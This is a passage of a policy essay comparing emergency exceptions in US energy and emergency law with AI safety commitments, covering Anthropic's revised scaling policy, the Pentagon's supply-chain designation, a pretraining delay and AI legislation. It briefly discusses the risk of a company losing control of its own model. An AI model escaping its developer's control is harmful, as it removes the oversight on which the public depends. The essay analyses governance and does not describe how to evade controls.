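| If a rival is careless | OpenAI may lower its requirements | Google DeepMind may not adopt its own protocols | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
| What the company must establish first | The risks have changed, and the adjustment adds little to them | Nothing specified | Nothing; it needs evidence about rivals before the duty to delay applies |
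| Public notice | Yes | None specified | None specified |
| What remains | Safeguards stronger than the rival's | Nothing specified | Current protections against known chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic kept or added some safeguards that do not depend on what rivals do. It promises to maintain its existing protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, and it publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Its policy also provides for outside reviewers, who may publish their disagreements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

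### Whether one company's restraint reduces the risk

Anthropic says it made the change because the risk that matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. It argues that if one company paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that Anthropic did not feel "that it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

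The argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model provides it, so safeguards on one model prevent little if an equally capable model without them is already available. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, a rival's carelessness doesn't make that model safer, and a second uncontrollable system adds to the risk. An exception that covered only misuse would be much easier to defend than one that covers every catastrophic risk.

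Anthropic also acted before the problem appeared. It wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The Energy Department similarly cited shortages forecast for 2027 and later as a reason to keep Campbell open in 2025. Both forecasts may be right, but they don't explain why the safeguards had to be dropped so early.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees trust as the main issue. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake from the start. He has a point, because a promise that a company is sure to break under pressure only misleads people, and lawmakers are better off knowing they can't rely on it. But a company is most tempted to go ahead when rivals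 are close, so that is when a promise to pause matters most. Anthropic's new promises stop applying then, unless the rivals are careful too.

Amodei gives a reason to think one company's restraint can spread. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but argues that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead also encourages others to race.

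Companies can't easily solve the problem by agreeing to slow down. Amodei calls some of the most useful kinds of coordination "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, given that Anthropic is winning the race and has told investors about enormous potential revenue. A legal rule that applied to every company would deal with both difficulties.

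### The Defense Department's demand

Military demand also put pressure on company safeguards. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, and two of its executives cited the global competition for AI leadership. Both companies changed their rules voluntarily, but in 2026 the Defense Department tried to make Anthropic change its rules too.

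Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In later negotiations, the department asked to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

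Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. One reason to take its position seriously is that in a democracy, elected officials and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose the targets. Another is that a commander can't wait for a supplier's lawyers to interpret a contract. The department's lawyers also argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its lines.

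Anthropic answered that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can build a detailed picture of anyone's life from data the government may legally buy. If the law has that gap, "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit on surveillance.

On February 26, two days after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, Amodei refused to remove the two military limits. He said that officials had threatened to end the contract, to label the company a supply-chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because the label implies that Claude is a danger to the military, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

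The next day, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced measures against Anthropic on social media. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a client note from the law firm Wiley, calls these posts "directives" to designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. This supports Anthropic's general complaint about acting alone, because the department could go straight to a competitor after Anthropic refused it.

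### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The department eventually relied on supply-chain law. The threat to use the Defense Production Act still matters because the Act is the government's broadest power over private production, and nobody had tested it on a company's AI safeguards.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept and fill orders needed for national defense ahead of its other business. During the Covid pandemic, the government used this power to get ventilators from General Motors. The Act also allows the government to lend money to manufacturers and to demand information from companies. President Biden's reporting rule for AI developers was based on the power to demand information. Congress let a separate power to seize property lapse in 1953.

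The government could probably use the Act to put the military ahead of Anthropic's other customers when computing power is short. It could also make a good case for requiring Anthropic to sell the military a version of Claude that the company already sells to others.

It is harder to use the Act to order a company to remove a safeguard. The regulations under the Act let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its limits on use are among those terms. The department could reply that a usage policy is not a term of sale in the ordinary sense, or that Anthropic had already agreed to special terms for government customers.

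Whether the government could use the Act to remove a safeguard would largely depend on where the safeguard is. If it exists only in the contract, the company could drop it without changing any software. But developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and removing that training means building a different product. The Act lets the government get goods and services quickly, and reading it as a power to redesign them would stretch its meaning. An order to retrain Claude could also raise a free speech claim, because Anthropic would argue that the government was dictating the model's output. No court has decided these points.

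### Two designations and two courts

The department used two laws to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Both exist mainly to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems, and officials normally use such labels for companies from hostile countries. The first law covers sabotage by an adversary, and the second covers manipulation by any person. Each required Hegseth to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Anthropic had to challenge the two labels in different courts (Anthropic, 2026).

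| Date in 2026 | Designation under defense procurement law (San Francisco) | Designation under general procurement law (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | A judge temporarily blocks it | |
| April | | The court refuses to suspend it |
| August | A judge finds it unlawful | |
| September 25 | | The court upholds it, two votes to one |

In March, the San Francisco judge called the department's move "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. The ruling left the department free to hire another company. After the August ruling, Undersecretary Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The second designation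 was still in force.

The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation in April, and the war with Iran was a major factor. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted by MeriTalk. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

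The final decision came two weeks after the same court ruled against the Energy Department over Campbell. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Defense Department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk that the law covers. Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

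The majority's concern has some substance, because a military that builds a model into its systems comes to depend on the supplier's continued cooperation. But this is a reason to choose another supplier, and the designation goes further by barring defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. It also treats an openly negotiated limit much like hidden sabotage. CCIA, a technology industry group, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

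Anthropic kept its two limits, but the department made them expensive to keep. Other companies considering a similar limit now know that they could lose business from the department's contractors as well as from the military.

### Six weeks without a training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China.

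The AI Futures Project thinks the delay is much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the group's median estimate of a two-to-three-day delay in dangerous capabilities is slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the later training run will benefit.

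Waiting before using a finished model for research has a larger effect. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait with each new frontier model, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such a wait would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
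|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research; 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The waits add up because each model helps build the next. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. All the figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research.

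Critics think the small numbers show that Anthropic is offering too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that Amodei proposes slowing to about 85. Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China.

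The same numbers also weaken the case against short pauses. If six weeks of extra security work delays progress by only a few days, a company can do it even with a rival close behind. The two-or-three-day figure also understates the benefit, since the work was meant to put better security in place before the model existed. Investors did not seem alarmed either. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

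None of this shows that Anthropic could have kept its original promise. A six-week delay with a planned end sets a company back much less than a pause that lasts until it has solved a hard safety problem. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would use the computing power for later stages of training. The independent evaluators who now work inside the company may be able to find out.

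### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and military secrets. According to Digg's summary of the story, the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

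The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which nine months earlier had punished Anthropic for limiting the use of Claude. In both cases officials wanted more control over what the technology did, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. But the request shows that national security can be a reason to slow down, even in a field where China would gain from getting ahead.

Slowing down here would mostly hurt defenders. Engineers can replace a weak code only after somebody finds the weakness, and replacing codes across the internet takes years. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slower research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. But publishing an attack before the repairs are ready would immediately help thieves and foreign spies. A short pause makes the most sense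 if the two companies are well ahead of everyone else and engineers use the time to prepare repairs.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

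## Which institutional designs held and which gave way

Some of the safeguards described so far survived a claim of emergency or of a race with China, and others gave way within weeks. Part of the difference comes from the rules for making exceptions, which determine whether a court can review an exception, when it ends, who else has to agree, and who pays for it. Politics, judges and the dangers also varied from case to case, so a comparison can suggest that a feature helped but can rarely prove it.

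### A trigger that courts can check

Section 202(c) lists the possible causes of an emergency, and the Federal Power Act lets opponents challenge an order in an appeals court. According to Inside Climate News, the administration told the judges in the Campbell case that it alone could decide whether an energy emergency existed. The D.C. Circuit disagreed and read the section as allowing federal action only when states, utilities and grid operators are "unable or unwilling to respond".

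Kranz points out that the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, makes no provision for courts to review a president's declaration. The government says the Clean Air Act makes no provision for them to review the president's findings either, and no court has yet ruled on those findings.

Even where courts can review whether the conditions for using emergency powers were met, they may rule too late. The Campbell ruling came almost 16 months after the order it struck down, and in December 2026 the plant was still under orders to stay open.

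Under the Militia Act of 1792, a president could call out the militia against an insurrection only after a Supreme Court justice or district judge certified that local law enforcement could not cope, according to *The Constitution and Emergencies* (Canaparo and Larkin, 2023). When farmers in western Pennsylvania rebelled against a whiskey tax in 1794, George Washington applied for a certificate and received it within days. The judge had to answer much the same question as the D.C. Circuit in 2026, which was whether people closer to the problem could handle it. Congress dropped the requirement in 1795, although it had barely delayed Washington.

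### Truman's steel mills and Trump's tariffs

In both 1952 and 2026, the Supreme Court struck down an extraordinary economic measure that a president had called necessary. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. Truman argued that a stoppage would deprive soldiers of weapons. The companies sued, and less than two months later the court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

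Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither allowed the seizure. Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947.

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has had more influence since. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes, as Truman had. Jackson also suspected that the framers deliberately left general emergency powers out of the Constitution because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He concluded, in a passage quoted by Canaparo and Larkin, that a country with such powers stays free only if someone other than the president controls them.

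Truman's fears had some basis. The steelworkers struck for 53 days after the ruling, and his defense secretary complained of serious damage to arms production. But the Taft-Hartley Act gave Truman another option, a court order delaying the strike for 80 days. He declined to seek one, partly because the union had already waited about 100 days at the government's request.

In the Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government conceded that presidents have no tariff power of their own in peacetime. It argued that Congress had granted that power through the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. Trump had used the act to set tariffs on nearly every country, and the total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 percent.

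Six justices agreed that the law did not authorize tariffs, for several reasons:

- IEEPA uses nine verbs to describe what a president may do about foreign trade and property, and none of them refers to tariffs or duties. Congress uses those words when it grants tariff powers.
- The power to regulate something does not ordinarily include the power to tax it, and the government could not name another statute in which it did.
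- IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.
- No president had used the law for tariffs in about 50 years.

Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to use clear language when it hands over a power of great importance. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of his opinion. The government argued that emergency laws should be exempt because their purpose is flexibility. Roberts rejected this, citing Jackson's warning and the dozens of IEEPA emergencies still in force. The government had also stressed the stakes, projecting that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion. Roberts thought such high stakes made it less likely that Congress had handed over the decision in vague words.

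Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Roberts's view of emergency laws therefore had only three votes, and a later court could treat the question as open.

In both cases, the court ruled that the president lacked the power even if there was an emergency, and did not decide whether there was one. Judges can rule this way without knowing much about steel or trade. This stops presidents from claiming more power than a law gives them, but it does little when Congress has clearly granted a power and the president uses it on weak facts. Section 202(c) explicitly covers a shortage of power plants, so the judges in the Campbell case had to consider what kind of shortage counts.

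### An expiry date

In September 2023 the Energy Department responded to a Texas heat wave with a section 202(c) order that let 17 generating units exceed their pollution limits for four hours on each of two days. The limits then applied again. The Congressional Research Service says this was the shortest order it could identify.

The department's orders to delay plant closures have time limits too, but by October 2026 it had extended the orders for all seven plants at least once. It extended its orders for only about a quarter of the heat waves and storms in the Congressional Research Service's list, which goes back to 2000. Bad weather ends within days or weeks, but a shortage of power plants will probably still exist after 90 days, and the official who declared the emergency can then renew the order.

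National emergencies have followed the same pattern, although each lapses after a year unless the president renews it. In 1973 senators were shocked to find four national emergencies in force, one dating from 1933. By 2022 there were at least 40, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

An expiry date works better if someone other than the official who holds the power controls the renewal. The Constitution forbids Congress to fund the Army for more than two years at a time, with no exception for war or invasion. A president who wants to keep the Army has to go back to Congress for more money, and every president has done so.

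The Energy Bills Relief Act, a bill in Congress, would limit all section 202(c) orders to 90 days, a limit that now applies only to orders that may conflict with environmental law. The change would make little difference if the department could still renew the orders. The bill would do more by restricting the power to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months. Under that restriction, the department could not have cited a shortage forecast for 2027 to keep Campbell open in 2025.

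### A request from someone outside

From 2000 to 2024, under presidents of both parties, the Energy Department used section 202(c) only after a utility, grid operator or public authority asked it to. This meant that someone who knew the grid had to vouch for the emergency. The custom still holds for short crises. During the heat waves of summer 2026, several grid operators asked for emergency orders and got them.

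The custom ended for plant closures with the Campbell order. It was never law, so it lasted only as long as energy secretaries chose to follow it. A Senate bill, the No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act, would make it law for orders that delay closures. Under the bill, the department could delay a closure only if the grid operator asked and there was no other way to meet the emergency.

A request rule could also block a necessary order, because a grid operator that has approved a closure may be slow to admit a mistake. PJM did not ask for the order that kept the Eddystone units open, but it issued a statement supporting the order afterwards. Still, an operator that believes it needs a plant loses little by having to say so in advance.

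### Authority split between the states and Washington

Michigan was well prepared to fight the Campbell order because its utility commission had already studied the closure and its attorney general could go to court. The D.C. Circuit then based its test on the states' long-standing control over power plants. Divided authority has also helped state AI laws, since a president cannot cancel them and Congress has not agreed to preempt them.

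The same division gives little protection when a state favors the exemption. Mississippi's regulator decided that xAI's turbines needed no permits, and a civil rights organization had to bring the challenge. States can also give in to federal pressure, as Louisiana did when the White House threatened its broadband money.

Electricity crosses state lines, which is a real argument for federal control as well. The grid operator MISO serves parts of 15 states, so a plant closure that suits Michigan could in principle leave Illinois short of power. That was not a problem here, since Illinois and Minnesota sided with Michigan.

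### A legislature's power to end an emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority vote in both chambers, without the president's agreement. Many laws of the time included this kind of power, called a legislative veto. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the United States, and the House of Representatives used a legislative veto to reverse that decision. The court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

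Congress amended the Act in 1985 to match the ruling. The president can now veto a resolution ending an emergency, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override. In the oral argument over Trump's tariffs, Justice Gorsuch called the result "a one-way ratchet" of power toward the president.

Trump's border wall tested the new rule. In 2019, after Congress gave him only part of the money he wanted, he declared an emergency at the Mexican border. This let him use a military construction law that presidents had used only twice before, for the Gulf War and after the September 11 attacks. "I didn't need to do this," he said, but he would "rather do it much faster".

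Both chambers voted twice that year to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the first veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds needed. The Senate voted 53 to 36 to override the second, 7 votes short. Joe Biden revoked the emergency when he became president in January 2021.

Since *Chadha*, only one resolution to end an emergency has become law, the one that ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023. Biden opposed it but signed it, and he had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

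Several reformers want emergencies to end, rather than continue, if Congress does nothing. Under a 2019 bill by Republican Senator Mike Lee, an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A bill the Democratic-controlled House passed in 2021 set the limit at 20 days. The Cato Institute supports this approach but warns that Lee's bill exempted IEEPA, the basis of more than 90 percent of modern emergency declarations. Members of Congress could still approve emergencies out of party loyalty, but they would at least have to vote for them.

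### An independent regulator

In September 2017, Energy Secretary Rick Perry asked the federal energy regulator, FERC, to order higher payments for power plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site, mostly coal and nuclear plants. Perry argued that the grid could fail in a crisis without these plants. FERC unanimously rejected the proposal in January 2018, though Trump had nominated four of its five members. In *Energy Emergencies*, Stein (2020) cites this failed attempt to rescue the coal industry as an example of how presidents can misuse emergency claims.

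Perry needed FERC because it controls the rules for wholesale electricity prices. In 2025 Secretary Wright could keep Campbell open without the commission because section 202(c) gives that power to the Energy Department, while FERC decided who would pay. Consumer groups argued that customers should not have to fund plants that had not been shown to benefit them, but FERC rejected their objections for Campbell and Eddystone in August 2025, according to Kranz.

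FERC was involved in both disputes, so its expertise cannot explain why the results differed. It could stop a policy only when the law required its agreement. A regulator's members also need protection against dismissal, and Trump put that protection in doubt when he removed a nuclear commissioner without giving a cause.

### Who pays

During the Second World War, the government took over coal mines to prevent strikes. The Pewee Coal Company, which owned a small mine, sued over losses from a wage increase it had to pay while the government was in control. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the company's property and owed it compensation. The sum was only a little over $2,200, but the principle is useful because if the government must pay for an emergency measure, officials have a reason to ask whether it is worth the money, and Congress can see what it costs.

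The Campbell orders cost the Energy Department almost nothing because, as Danis notes, electricity customers will pay for them. Those customers had no say in the policy. The No Big Fossil Bailouts bill would require the department to consider the effect on customers before renewing an order, but customers would still pay for the orders.

Winning in court may not get the money back quickly either. The tariff ruling gave no guidance on whether or how to refund more than $200 billion the government had already collected, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*.

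If the government has to pay, an official with a tight budget might hesitate in a genuine crisis. Congress could avoid this by setting aside an emergency fund and requiring officials to report publicly how they spent it.

### Two nuclear programs in the Cold War

The arms race with the Soviet Union put two American nuclear programs under pressure for decades, with very different results. The first produced plutonium in reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and made plutonium bomb parts at Rocky Flats, near Denver. The second built and ran the reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers.

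| | Weapons plants | Navy reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in charge | The Atomic Energy Commission and later the Energy Department, working through private contractors | Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the civilian nuclear agency |
| Who enforced safety | The agency that also set production targets | The same office, with its own inspectors at shipyards and laboratories |
| Outside regulator | None with real power until the 1980s | None with power to license; civilian experts reviewed designs and gave advice |
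| Record | Large releases of radioactive material, major fires, and soil and groundwater contamination | Thousands of reactor-years at sea without a reported reactor accident |
| Later reform | Courts, Congress and states imposed outside checks from 1984 | The president and Congress preserved the office's authority in the 1980s |

Hanford left behind about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, and roughly a third of them have leaked or are thought to have. In December 1949 its operators deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding countryside, apparently to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants. Residents did not find out until 1986. Rocky Flats had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969.

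The nuclear weapons plants regulated themselves largely because the Atomic Energy Act exempted them from outside licensing and secrecy hid their operations from outsiders. In 1984 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that hazardous waste law applied to a weapons plant at Oak Ridge. Congress created an independent safety board for the weapons plants in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations. In June 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats to investigate environmental crimes, and the plant's contractor later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. A 1992 law allowed states to fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous waste rules.

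No independent regulator had power over the Navy's program either, but the program had a strong internal authority under Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran it for more than three decades. His office was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so it could not pass problems to anyone else. It trained the operators, and its inspectors reported directly to headquarters. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan issued an order giving the director an eight-year term and direct access to the secretaries of energy and the Navy. Congress later made these arrangements law.

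The loss of the submarine *Thresher* qualifies the Navy's record. It sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe burst and the reactor shut down, which left it without enough power to surface. The reactor's safety system may have contributed to the loss, although this was not a nuclear accident. The Navy then introduced a strict program for certifying submarine hulls and pipes, and it has not lost a certified submarine since.

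### What differed besides design

Safety mattered more directly to the Navy than to the weapons plants. Submarine crews lived close to the reactor, so an officer who ignored a fault risked his own life. A serious accident in a foreign port would have been impossible to hide, and other countries might have banned the ships. At the weapons plants, managers earned praise for output, and much of the harm came slowly to people who did not know about it. Hanford also began in a wartime rush, and separating plutonium from used fuel produces far more liquid waste than running a sealed reactor.

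Rickover's leadership partly explains the Navy's safety record, and no statute can supply a leader like him. Military discipline alone did not make reactors safe. In 1961, an accident at a test reactor in Idaho, part of the Army's smaller reactor program, killed three men.

Outside authorities did the most to control the weapons plants in the late 1980s and early 1990s, as the rivalry with the Soviet Union was ending. That timing makes it hard to know whether a court or a state could have stopped production at Rocky Flats in 1955, when officials believed the country's survival depended on it.

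The energy and emergency cases also differed in ways that have little to do with design. FERC rejected the coal rescue when electricity demand was almost flat, so Perry's warning was easier to dismiss than Wright's. Truman was one of the most unpopular presidents on record when he seized the steel mills. It also matters which judges hear a case. President Obama had appointed all three judges in the Campbell case, while Trump had appointed the two who upheld the Defense Department's case against Anthropic two weeks later. The legal questions were quite different, though, so party may explain little of the contrast. Trump had also appointed two of the six justices who ruled against the tariffs.

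### How freely the executive should act

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that courts and legislatures should largely defer to the executive in an emergency. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they point out that officials have secret information, can act quickly and can change course when they learn more. Judges know less about the danger, and people may die if a court guesses wrong. Judges can also panic, so there is no reason to assume they will weigh security against liberty better than officials do. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that public opinion and elections restrain modern presidents more than legal limits do.

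The Energy Department made a similar argument in the Campbell case. According to Utility Dive, it told the court that the secretary did not have to "prepare any particular analysis", because the law leaves the decision to his judgment. Another reason for flexibility is that laws written in advance may not fit the next crisis. Stein notes that Congress wrote most presidential energy powers with fuel shortages in mind. When the pandemic caused a glut in April 2020 and the price of oil fell to minus $37 a barrel, those laws gave the president few ways to respond.

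Campbell is a poor case for deference, though. Consumers Energy had announced the closure in 2021, which left four years to study it. The department relied on public figures from MISO and had no secret information about the Midwest's electricity supply. Voters offered little protection, because a customer in Minnesota who pays for a Michigan coal plant is unlikely to choose a president on that basis. The argument for deference also weakens over time, as courts and legislatures learn what officials knew at the start.

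After the attacks of September 11, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that an emergency should become harder to extend the longer it lasts. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which parliament can extend an emergency once by a simple majority but needs 60 percent after that.

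If Ackerman's rule had applied to the energy emergency of January 2025, Trump would have needed the votes of a majority in Congress within weeks, and of 80 percent by about the end of July, to keep it in force. The emergency would almost certainly have ended. Supporters of the declaration could fairly object that a fifth of the legislature should not be able to end a real emergency, such as a long war. Ackerman designed the rule for emergency measures against terrorism, above all detention without trial, where a long emergency does particular harm. A lower final threshold might suit energy better, since even requiring a simple majority to extend an emergency would be a stronger check than the one Congress has now.

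Stein argues that a government can act fast without giving up accountability, though much of this debate assumes otherwise. She sorts emergency laws into those that give power to the president alone, those that let an agency act by itself, and those that let an agency act only after the president has declared an emergency. She argues that an agency with technical knowledge can often share the decision without causing much delay. This is especially true in energy, where engineers at FERC and the Energy Department already monitor the grid.

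The Campbell orders show a weakness in relying on any expert agency. Congress gave the section 202(c) power to the Energy Department, which has plenty of experts, but the secretary who signs the orders works for the president and shares his preference for coal. Stein's argument is stronger if one of the agencies sharing the power is independent. The Congressional Research Service mentions the option of requiring FERC or another body to review emergency orders. Under such a rule, the secretary could still act at once in a storm, and FERC would have up to 90 days to decide whether an extension was justified, longer than the few days Washington's judge needed.

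### The same features in AI safeguards

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain no emergency exception. The closest provision in SB 53 lets a company leave out parts of its published safety framework to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but the company must explain what kind of information it removed and why.

Besides its exclusion for military and national security uses, the EU AI Act has a narrow emergency clause for high-risk systems, such as software that runs critical infrastructure. A national authority may temporarily let a company put such a system into use before it has passed its checks, but only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, and only if the company submits a justified request. The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. The clause has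 several features that section 202(c) lacks, but it does not cover the duties on frontier models. Since the EU has postponed most high-risk duties until December 2027, there has been little reason to use the clause.

The comparison with energy law breaks down in several places:

- **Requests.** A grid operator asking for an emergency order usually wants to keep the lights on. In AI, the companies that know the most about a model are often the ones that would profit from an exception.
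- **Measurement.** Planners have a common target for electricity shortages, so a judge can compare an official's claim with an accepted standard. There is no agreed limit for catastrophic risk from AI.
- **Reversal.** A court can let a coal plant close a year late. It cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, and in 16 months a developer may release several new generations.
- **The source of pressure.** Expiry dates and triggers restrain officials who want to suspend a rule. They do nothing to stop Congress from preempting a state law or a company from rewriting its own framework.

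| Feature | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act | Company safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for exceptions that courts can check | No emergency exception | No emergency exception | Yes for high-risk systems; no emergency exception for frontier models | No; the company decides whether its exception applies |
| Expiry date for exceptions | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes for high-risk systems | No |
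| Outside request or public notice | The company must publish changes to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Similar to SB 53 | A request and notice to other governments for high-risk exceptions | OpenAI promises public notice; Google DeepMind and Anthropic specify none for their exceptions |
| Divided authority | Yes, unless Congress preempts the law | Yes, unless Congress preempts the law | Yes; the Commission enforces frontier duties and national authorities enforce most others | No |
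| Vote needed to weaken it | State legislature, or Congress through preemption | State legislature, or Congress through preemption | European Parliament and member states | None; the company publishes a new version |
| Independent regulator | No; the state attorney general enforces the law | Partly; an office in the state's financial regulator oversees developers | Partly; the AI Office belongs to the Commission | No; Anthropic has outside reviewers and a trust that approves them |
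| Cost to those who break the rules | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | For frontier developers, up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fine under the framework itself |
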